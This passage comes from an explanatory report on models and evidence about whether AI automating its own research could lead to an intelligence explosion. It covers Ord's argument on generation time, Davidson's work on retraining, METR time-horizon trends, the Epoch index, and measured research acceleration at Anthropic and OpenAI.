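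The estimate from the first version also varies with the data and method used. With data from 2020 onwards, σ is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so 1 is within one standard error of the estimate. With a different way of calculating the price of computing, σ is 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe their alternative estimates as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters in their theory.

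An elasticity just below 1 would rule out a singularity but allow a very large burst. If both inputs start with equal weight, unlimited labour could multiply effective research about 300-fold at σ = 0.89, but only double it at σ = 1/2. The size of a burst therefore depends on how far σ is below 1, and these data are much too uncertain to establish that.

Knowing how much researchers can learn from small experiments would help. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They also expect AI researchers to choose experiments better, catch mistakes before running them and stop them as soon as the result is clear. More efficient algorithms do not help if companies use them to train larger models, because the experiments must then grow in proportion. A fixed advantage from small experiments does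 not help in the long run either. Fixed hardware could support an explosion under the second version only if AI kept getting better at predicting the properties of large models from small ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes a similar bottleneck in its AI Futures Model, which it released at the end of 2025 and updated in 2026. In the model, machines take over coding first and later "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Automating all the coding speeds up research only up to a limit, because experiments still need computing power. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. With computing power fixed, progress accelerates only if AI's taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates in some runs of the model and levels off in others.

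### Feedback between technologies

In practice, computing power would keep growing. AI could also help design the next chips, and the money it earned could pay for more of them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes these effects in a model where research in each technology makes research in the others more productive. The podcast page *Will AI transform economic growth?* lists the model's three technological loops as software quality, hardware quality and general technological progress. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all these loops combined are stronger than the diminishing returns.

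Loops that are too weak on their own can be strong enough together. Suppose r is 0.8 for software, so that software alone would slow down. For AI chips, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of about 5 for the years 2006 to 2022, measured by computing power per dollar. Let AI do all the software research and 5 per cent of the chip research. If AI labour doubles, software improves by 0.8 doublings. Effort in chip research rises by a twentieth of a doubling, which improves chips by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 doublings. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour, and together they add 1.05 doublings. Every doubling now brings slightly more than another doubling, and growth accelerates. (This example assumes that companies can replace their chips immediately and that duplication is no worse than it was in the past.)

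Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation with the same machine shares, in which software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 per cent automated. With other values set to match trends in AI progress, they found a singularity within six years. Their central case is therefore hyperbolic growth, and the machine share outside software research barely has to rise at first.

The result in the chip example depends on AI making up for scarce human work, so that more AI labour keeps adding to progress without limit. If research instead needed every task in a fixed proportion, doing 5 per cent of the work instantly would speed research up by a factor of only 1/0.95, or about 5 per cent, however capable AI became. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks do not change the outcome if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The deciding assumption is then how fast chip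 design and the rest of the economy are automated, as it was for the human-only tasks within AI research.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback already is while people still do much of the research. They let AI's contribution grow with its capabilities rather than fixing the share of research that machines do. They hold the number of human researchers and the computing power for training constant. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the growth rate of efficiency rises under these conditions.

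Their test uses the total elasticity, the percentage by which the pace of algorithmic improvement changes when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. This is the feedback exponent p, except that it can change over time. It is the sum of two effects:

p = (1 − β) + (effect of efficiency on capability) × (effect of capability on the pace of improvement)

The term 1 − β describes how past discoveries affect new ones, as in Jones's equation, and the product describes the feedback loop through AI. If β is 0.8, the loop must contribute more than 0.8 for p to exceed 1. It would contribute 0.9 if 1 per cent more efficiency raised capability by 1 per cent and 1 per cent more capability made research 0.9 per cent faster, but only 0.45 if either effect were half as strong.

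To estimate the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that each point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9 per cent since the first coding agents came out. At that rate, research productivity doubles about every 8 points, rather than every 5 as it would at 15 per cent.

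The loop is therefore at roughly three fifths of the necessary strength. If that stayed constant and β were 0.8, p would be about 0.7, and with no growth in computing power or staff, efficiency would rise roughly as the cube of time. The central estimate for the present therefore gives power-law growth, though actual progress is faster because companies keep adding chips and people.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the 9 per cent figure to change, because they see ample evidence that it has been rising recently. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. An acceleration could also begin and then fade if a bottleneck became more severe.

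The estimate is rough. Engineering is only part of research, and engineers may misjudge how much time AI saves them. Two of the paper's contributors at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft in a note on the July version. The September version still presents the comparison as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. METR (2026) adds that none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming, so a long and rapid acceleration remains possible.

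Faster progress in AI research would not necessarily spread to everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training runs more efficient, from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The loop requires only capabilities that help find better algorithms, so it could speed up inside AI companies without an equal change in what their systems can do for other people. It could also fail to speed up if AI becomes excellent at optimising a few measurable targets but not at the other kinds of discovery that progress depends on.

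Progress in software is also hard to measure with one number. Cunningham and colleagues report that training a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took 700 times less computing by 2026. This means efficiency doubled every nine months, slower than the six months that Eth and Davidson assumed. But this measure covers only one old target and leaves out new abilities. If the true pace is slower and the growth in research effort is the same, r is lower too.

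AI companies hold many of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Data on budgets would replace the assumption that research always uses a third as much computing as training. METR considers the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link. The most direct evidence about that effect would be the share of advances that comes from AI.

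## Ord's argument that the length of the feedback loop sets the limit

The estimates of r and p describe how strongly a gain in AI speeds up further research, but the equations behind them assume that each gain takes effect immediately. In practice, developers need months to design, train and deploy a new AI system. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord argues that this delay largely determines whether growth can approach infinity in a finite time. Unless the delay shrinks rapidly towards zero, growth may be faster than any exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

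### When a smooth equation reaches infinity

Ord begins by replacing kA^p with any function of capability:

dA/dt = f(A)

A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, and f stays above zero so that growth doesn't stall, capability becomes infinite at t*. For example, if f(A) = A^2 and A starts at 2, the integral is 1/2, so the singularity comes at t = 0.5.

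With f(A) = A log A, the integral is the logarithm of log A, which rises very slowly but has no upper limit, so there is no singularity. The solution is the double exponential A₀^(e^t). Its value is squared every 0.69 units of time, whereas an ordinary exponential doubles at regular intervals. Starting from 2, it reaches about 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3 and 2.7 × 10^16 at t = 4.

Under dA/dt = kA^p, growth faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. Models built on that equation therefore leave out a narrow zone in which growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a singularity. Kurzweil had already argued for growth in this zone, and Moravec had located the borderline at which singularities begin. Ord's case for the zone resembles Kurzweil's network analogy. If A is the number of AI researchers, each researcher's productivity might rise in proportion to log A as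 they learn from one another. But Ord concedes that ordinary diminishing returns could easily push growth out of the zone.

The integral covers every future value of A, so measurements over a limited range can't settle whether it is finite. Suppose f(A) is A^2 until A reaches a million and 1,000,000 × A after that. Starting from 2, capability grows as if it were heading for a singularity at t = 0.5, but it reaches a million just before then and grows only exponentially from there. Ord therefore treats a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a p below 1 as some evidence against it, but neither as proof. The same caution applies to the value of about 0.7 implied by the estimates of Cunningham and colleagues.

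### From a smooth curve to separate rounds

Real feedback usually happens in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the noise builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Listeners hardly notice such short steps, so a smooth equation describes the noise well enough. But a round of AI improvement can last months or years.

Suppose each round adds f(A) to A, the capability at the start of that round. If f(A) = A^2 and capability starts at 2, it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.26 million after the first four rounds. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, but capability stays finite after every round because each adds a finite amount. If a round takes one unit of time, capability in the smooth version of the equation becomes infinite halfway through the first round.

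Capability stays close to the smooth curve for longer when rounds are shorter. If rounds are a tenth as long and bring a tenth of the gain, capability at t = 0.3 is 3.9, compared with 5 on the smooth curve. At t = 0.5, when the smooth curve reaches infinity, capability is only 8.2. It passes a million at t = 1.

### Infinitely many rounds in a finite time

Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, a term taken from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It is the time from when an AI system starts work on its successor to when that successor is ready to do the same. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit into any finite period, so a singularity is impossible however much each round adds.

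A singularity is possible if the generation time, the length of one round of the feedback loop, shrinks fast enough. If rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into a year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the loop completes about 12,000 rounds in ten years, but never infinitely many in a finite time.

Ord's theorem is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if infinitely many rounds of the feedback loop fit into a finite time and the gains from all the rounds add up without limit. The gains can shrink from round to round as long as their sum has no limit. But even very large gains cannot make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough.

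Two of Ord's examples show how sharp the division is. In one, round n takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A, yet there is no singularity. The other does produce a singularity, although round n adds only 1/n to A, because the round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year.

But the loop without a singularity grows much faster in practice. If A starts at 1, it grows to a 620-digit number in 25 months. In the loop with a singularity, A takes about 64 years to rise by 100 and reaches infinity after about 101 years. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI would improve over any period that matters to people alive today.

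### Why a vanishing doubling time is not enough

Ord calculates the doubling time by dividing the length of a round (the generation time) by the number of doublings in that round. The table shows the results for the series 2, 6, 42 and so on, assuming that each round takes a year.

| Round | Capability at the end | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 42 | 4.3 months |
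| 3 | 1,806 | 2.2 months |
| 4 | 3.26 million | 1.1 months |
| 5 | 1.07 × 10^13 | 17 days |

The doubling time roughly halves every year and approaches zero, yet capability never becomes infinite. Each round contains about twice as many doublings as the one before, but a year still has to pass before the next round can build on them.

Two other models support Ord's result. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to Jones's equation for machine research, so that better software enlarges the machine workforce only after developers deploy it. They prove that with this delay, no value of r produces a singularity. If r is above 1, growth approaches a double exponential whose pace depends only on r and the delay. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of digits in A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

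The delay model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* tracks a small improvement through successive development cycles. Suppose each cycle takes six months and the improvement leads to twice as much extra progress in the next cycle. Adding researchers or chips can then speed up the amplification, but to no more than one doubling every six months. To go faster, developers would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the feedback.

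### A floor under the generation time

Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make generation times arbitrarily short. If they stop falling and each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth settles into a new exponential. He finds the following sequence quite plausible:

1. While people do all the research, AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter. The growth rate rises, and progress is faster than exponential.
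3. Once AI does everything and rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again at a much faster, machine pace.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and growth levels off.

Even if rounds have a minimum length, the acceleration could look like the start of a singularity for years. Suppose every round doubles capability, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years, and capability is infinite at the end. With a minimum of one month, the first 24 rounds are the same and take 9.2 years. Capability then doubles every month and reaches about 8.6 billion times its starting level at the ten-year mark.

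A minimum round length rules out a singularity, but the pace of growth after people drop out of the loop also depends on how much each round achieves. Growth is exponential if every round brings the same percentage gain. If each round brought a larger percentage gain than the last, as in the series 2, 6, 42, growth would stay faster than exponential even with rounds of fixed length. If each round added only a constant amount, capability would rise in a straight line.

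Ord lists several possible limits on an intelligence explosion. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead. Silicon chips may have limits well below what physics allows, and neural networks may be far from the best possible algorithms. Training data may lack the information that some skills require. Weaknesses in the AI that started the explosion could also make it stall early. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in something close to perfect rationality.

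### How the measure changes the picture

The phases may look different on another scale, just as chess programs can progress linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds. In a stronger example from Ord, a measure that rises as t^10 gains more every year, while its logarithm rises as 10 log t and gains less. Researchers can't say whether such progress is speeding up or slowing down unless they have a reason to prefer one scale.

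Whether growth has a singularity depends much less on the choice of scale than whether it is faster than exponential. A double exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when we take its logarithm. But if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. For example, the hyperbola A = 1/(1 − t) reaches infinity at t = 1. Its logarithm, B, is still only 6.9 when A has reached 1,000, but it follows dB/dt = e^B and also reaches infinity at t = 1.

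Some measures can become infinite without others doing so. If the average number of tasks between a system's mistakes went to infinity, its success rate would only reach 100 per cent. Ord compares this with a black hole's event horizon, where the mathematics first seemed to contain a singularity. Physicists took decades to establish that this apparent singularity came from their choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the centre.

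Ord's main practical example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord thinks it behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test, but it might still be unable to keep learning from experience, or might need far more examples than a person does.

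A similar problem arises when A stands for computational efficiency, as it usually does in economic models. Developers have recently improved AI largely by training it on problems whose answers a computer can check. Unlimited computing power might not help much in areas without such checks. AI could therefore still be worse than people at some intellectual work even after a singularity in efficiency.

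### Fast and slow loops together

Ord's theorem describes one feedback loop, but AI development has many. He estimates that one round takes decades for a new generation of chip-making technology, months for better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and seconds for changes to a scaffold (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). Forethought also finds the shortest delays in software and the longest in chip production, because manufacturers have to build new factories.

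In a smooth equation, even a weak feedback loop can produce a singularity if it acts instantly. Suppose p = 2, and 99 per cent of the feedback arrives three months late while the other 1 per cent arrives at once. The instant part on its own follows dA/dt = 0.01A^2, which takes at most 100 times as long to reach infinity as dA/dt = A^2. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover an extra channel of this kind. Ord's conclusion therefore requires a minimum generation time for every loop that could keep improving AI without limit.

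Ord argues that the very fast loops cover too little of the work to do that. An AI that repeatedly rewrote its own scaffold might improve for a while, but the underlying model would stay the same, and the gains would probably run out soon. If scaffolds could make a model at most ten times as capable, they would add a little over three doublings to each model, and further progress would have to wait for a better one. This seems reasonable for scaffolds, but Ord gives no measurement of how far all the fast methods together could go.

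Overlapping training runs don't remove the delay either. A company could start a three-month run and release a new model every month, but a model's discoveries would still take at least three months to reach a fully trained successor. The time between releases can therefore be much shorter than the generation time. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers.

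### Does every new model need months of training?

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), a research note he described as rough, Tom Davidson asked whether the slowest part of the software loop, training a new AI system, would prevent acceleration once AI did all the research. Training a leading system took about three months at the time.

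Davidson's simplest calculation treats a round as two steps, improving the software and then training the next model. To double the pace, AI has to complete both steps in half the time. He estimated that software efficiency must double about five times before AI finds improvements twice as fast. A sixth doubling can then halve the training time, if developers use it to train an equally capable model faster instead of a better one. Needing six doublings instead of five lowers the feedback exponent p only from 1.2 to about 1.17.

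Retraining slows progress more when acceleration is very fast. If the pace of software research would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, retraining means it doubles only with every two, and p falls from 2 to 1.5. But p stays above 1 in both cases. Davidson concluded that retraining would slow an explosion without stopping the acceleration.

This conflicts with Ord's argument only if training times can keep halving. After ten halvings, a 100-day run would take less than two and a half hours. Davidson assumed that developers could spread the work over enough chips to achieve this, and he warned that the delay would otherwise be much greater. If training time has a minimum, progress can still accelerate for a long time, but it no longer leads to a singularity.

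Davidson also simulated a sudden handover to AI, with software research about ten times faster than it was at the time. The table shows the months from the handover until capability becomes infinite in the model. A dash means he gave no result.

| Doublings needed to double the pace, without retraining | No retraining | Retraining, 30-day first run | Retraining, 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
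| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | – | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. The effect is larger than in the two-step calculation because AI takes over suddenly, before anyone has had time to shorten the training runs.

The simulations still reach infinity because they let retraining run continuously. Half of the computing power goes into research and the other half into further training of the same system. Better algorithms immediately make each further day of training more effective, and the improved system goes straight back to work. The model therefore has no minimum generation time. It also doesn't test the case in the note's title, in which developers have to train each new system from scratch.

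Davidson left out improvements that need no new pretraining, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model. He thought they might allow a very fast takeoff on their own. This is his biggest practical disagreement with Ord, who expects such gains to run out unless the model itself improves.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which Davidson co-wrote, leaves the question open. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and that nobody has direct evidence of how much such slow processes would hold back progress. Developers could keep improving a model after its initial training, or use more efficient methods to reach a given capability with less training, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either approach can go.

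### A tenfold speed-up without a singularity

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that AI's work on its own successors probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion, stressing the "probably". He doesn't conclude that the process would be safe. If progress with people alone would follow a curve A(t), AI could change it to A(10t), which has the same shape but runs ten times as fast, so each year would bring a decade of progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could reach ten times its present pace within about a year and a half of full automation, if past returns to research continued and no other bottleneck appeared.

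Ord fears that AI capabilities would then advance too fast for safety research, careful decision-making inside companies and society's response to keep up. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability.

Long rounds carry their own danger if each one raises capability a great deal, because people get no experience with the levels in between. In the series that begins 2, 6, 42, capability jumps from 1,806 to 3.26 million in a single round. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before much more powerful ones arrive.

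## What the record from 2023 to 2026 shows

Doubling times should lengthen if AI progress follows a power law, hold steady if it is exponential and keep shrinking if it is heading for a singularity. METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index are the two data series long enough for this test. Both cover the years in which AI went from suggesting lines of code to doing a noticeable part of the research at the companies that develop it.

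### Two doubling times from three models

METR gives AI agents self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can mark as passed or failed. It also pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks as fast as they can, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a fitted curve then relates each agent's success to the length of the task:

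chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Dividing h by 4^(1/β) gives the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes. (Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.)

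In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon therefore doubled about every 174 days between the first two models and about every 113 days between the last two. Taken literally, this is hyperbolic growth. The equation dA/dt = kA^p, where A is the horizon, fits all three points if p is about 1.19, and the horizon then becomes infinite in December 2027.

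That fit is very weak evidence, because an equation with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three rising points. The middle point, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is also uncertain. METR's confidence interval for it runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and the table shows the results at each end.

| Horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling time before it | Doubling time after it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 minutes | 223 days | 82 days |
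| 60 minutes | 174 days | 113 days |
| 106 minutes | 145 days | 171 days |

The doublings get longer in the last row, as they would under a power law. The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because METR tests the models on largely the same tasks. If those tasks were easier than METR assumed, all three horizons would shift in the same direction.

METR's trend lines use more models and also show the doubling time getting shorter. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. But these figures depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because the estimates for old models went down and those for new ones went up. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola.

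### Where the tasks run out

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20% and left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's unchanged, the later doubling time would be 130 days instead of 113, which is still shorter than 174.

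The shortage of data on long tasks causes larger problems. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest, and no task was longer than 30 hours. With so few long tasks, a model's results on short ones can distort its horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Removing those failures made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the horizon even though the model's record had improved.

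Without the tasks that METR has made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model came out about ten weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in the January figures. Growth from 320 minutes to 12 hours in that time implies one doubling every two months, while growth to 7 hours 11 minutes implies one every five and a half months. No single new model can show whether growth is speeding up when its result varies this much.

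The tasks also became too easy just before they could have distinguished exponential from hyperbolic growth. An exponential that doubles every 113 days and the hyperbola with p = 1.19 both pass through 320 minutes in November 2025. In early April 2026 the exponential reaches about 12 hours and the hyperbola about 15, a difference too small for METR to have detected. At the end of 2026 they reach about 63 and 350 hours. But METR has warned since May 2026, when it added its result for Claude Mythos Preview, that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

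Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon in May 2026, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months in June. Both are longer than the 89 days METR calculated for the period since 2024. They give no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking, but they don't prove that growth slowed, because they come from different models and methods.

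METR has since added tasks that would take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the update, some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The newest horizon data, from November 2026, therefore favour steady doubling on tasks that a computer can check.

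However, each doubling of the horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but it rises steadily for longer ones. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

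Correcting for difficulty makes the speed-up larger, because most of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place in the easy range. If that range counted for nothing, AI would have made one meaningful doubling in the first two years and 2.4 in the next nine months. This strengthens the case that progress accelerated at some point, but it doesn't show whether progress kept accelerating.

### The Epoch index and a change of pace in 2024

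The Epoch AI index covers the same years and does not depend on how long tasks take people. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 142 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate is 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year.

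Progress probably accelerated because of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an April 2026 report in which Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to these models. This new training method would have sped up progress even if people had invented it without any help from AI.

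The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight-line rise in the index is consistent with a horizon that keeps doubling. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double every four months, as the later readings suggest. Before April 2024 the index rose by about 8 points a year, which corresponds to a doubling every seven and a half months, close to METR's first estimate of seven months in March 2025.

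A single change of pace in 2024 can also explain the two doubling times in METR's January table. Suppose the horizon doubled every 7.6 months until April 2024 and every four months after that. GPT-4 came out in the slow period and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the fast one, so the average doubling time between them would be about 165 days. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, it would be about 122 days. METR's figures are 174 and 113 days. Two successive exponentials fit almost as well as a hyperbola, so a hyperbola isn't needed to explain the data.

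The latest score may be the start of another change, though one record score is too little to establish a new trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The trend for reasoning models before Astra, 14 to 16 points a year starting from GPT-5, gives 168 to 170 by that date. The difference of four to six points equals about one doubling of the horizon, or four months of progress.

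### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic publishes an index of the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" while people supervise. The company reports that this machine share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, based on ratings by its own models.

The share grew at least 26-fold in six months. It can't keep growing at that rate, because it would pass 100 per cent within another three months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Under that extrapolation, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

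Even a large machine share can have a small effect at first. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, under the limit on partial automation. But the index leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead. If that help made people a quarter faster at the other 74 per cent, research could be about 1.7 times as fast.

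OpenAI also relies on its own measurements. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had built an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, judged the results, and stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

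OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents' success rate at finishing tasks on their own rose between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but 35 per cent at launching them.

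### Naam's case against the benchmark trends

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. On real research tasks, he puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for tasks that may have been ambiguous or impossible. Converting the Epoch index into METR horizons gives about nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times his figures.

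Part of this gap arises because METR times paid workers who are new to each task. Someone who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the rest to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks leave out because a computer has to mark the answers.

A constant gap between benchmark and real-work horizons would delay automation without changing the shape of growth. If benchmark horizons are 33 times too long and both horizons double every four months, real work lags by about five doublings, or 20 months. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

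OpenAI's success rates suggest that Naam is right about 80% reliability, but the trend is quite different at 50%. METR's formula, fitted to the two groups of tasks, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling about every five months. Extending the same curves to 80% success gives about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This is a rough calculation from two success rates in each month, but it shows how both claims can be true, because agents got much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at short ones.

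Progress on longer tasks speeds up research if people can easily check the work and discard the failures. Unreliable agents are much less useful when someone must supervise every step. OpenAI also reports that researchers give agents increasingly complex work. If tasks of the same length got harder between March and October, the agents improved more than their success rates show.

The weakest results are for research judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't easily check the answers to such tasks, which makes it harder to train AI for them. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

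### Has the pace doubled at Anthropic?

Measures of how much AI speeds up individual researchers and whole companies vary widely. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In informal polls reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought. In a review in May, METR had criticised another survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its wording.

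OpenAI instead asked what researchers would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If output were proportional to staff, the first answer would mean agents make a team 1.7 times as productive. The same calculation for computing power gives 1.4. Both estimates still rest on opinions, but they are much lower than the figures for code and personal speed.

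The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company from August to October, using results from unreleased models and data on computing power, and conducted about 15 interviews with key staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

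METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, with high uncertainty. If progress was 1.9 times as fast, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. This is compatible with Anthropic's September system card, which found no sustained doubling of pace due to AI. But the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so AI may or may not have doubled the pace by October. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

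Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

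METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. The result covers only one company, Anthropic. Naam points out that it was catching up with its rivals for much of this period, so its pace could double while the industry's best score rose steadily. Unreleased models explain some of the difference too. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7 without the newest internal models, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 when it included them.

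### More money and more chips

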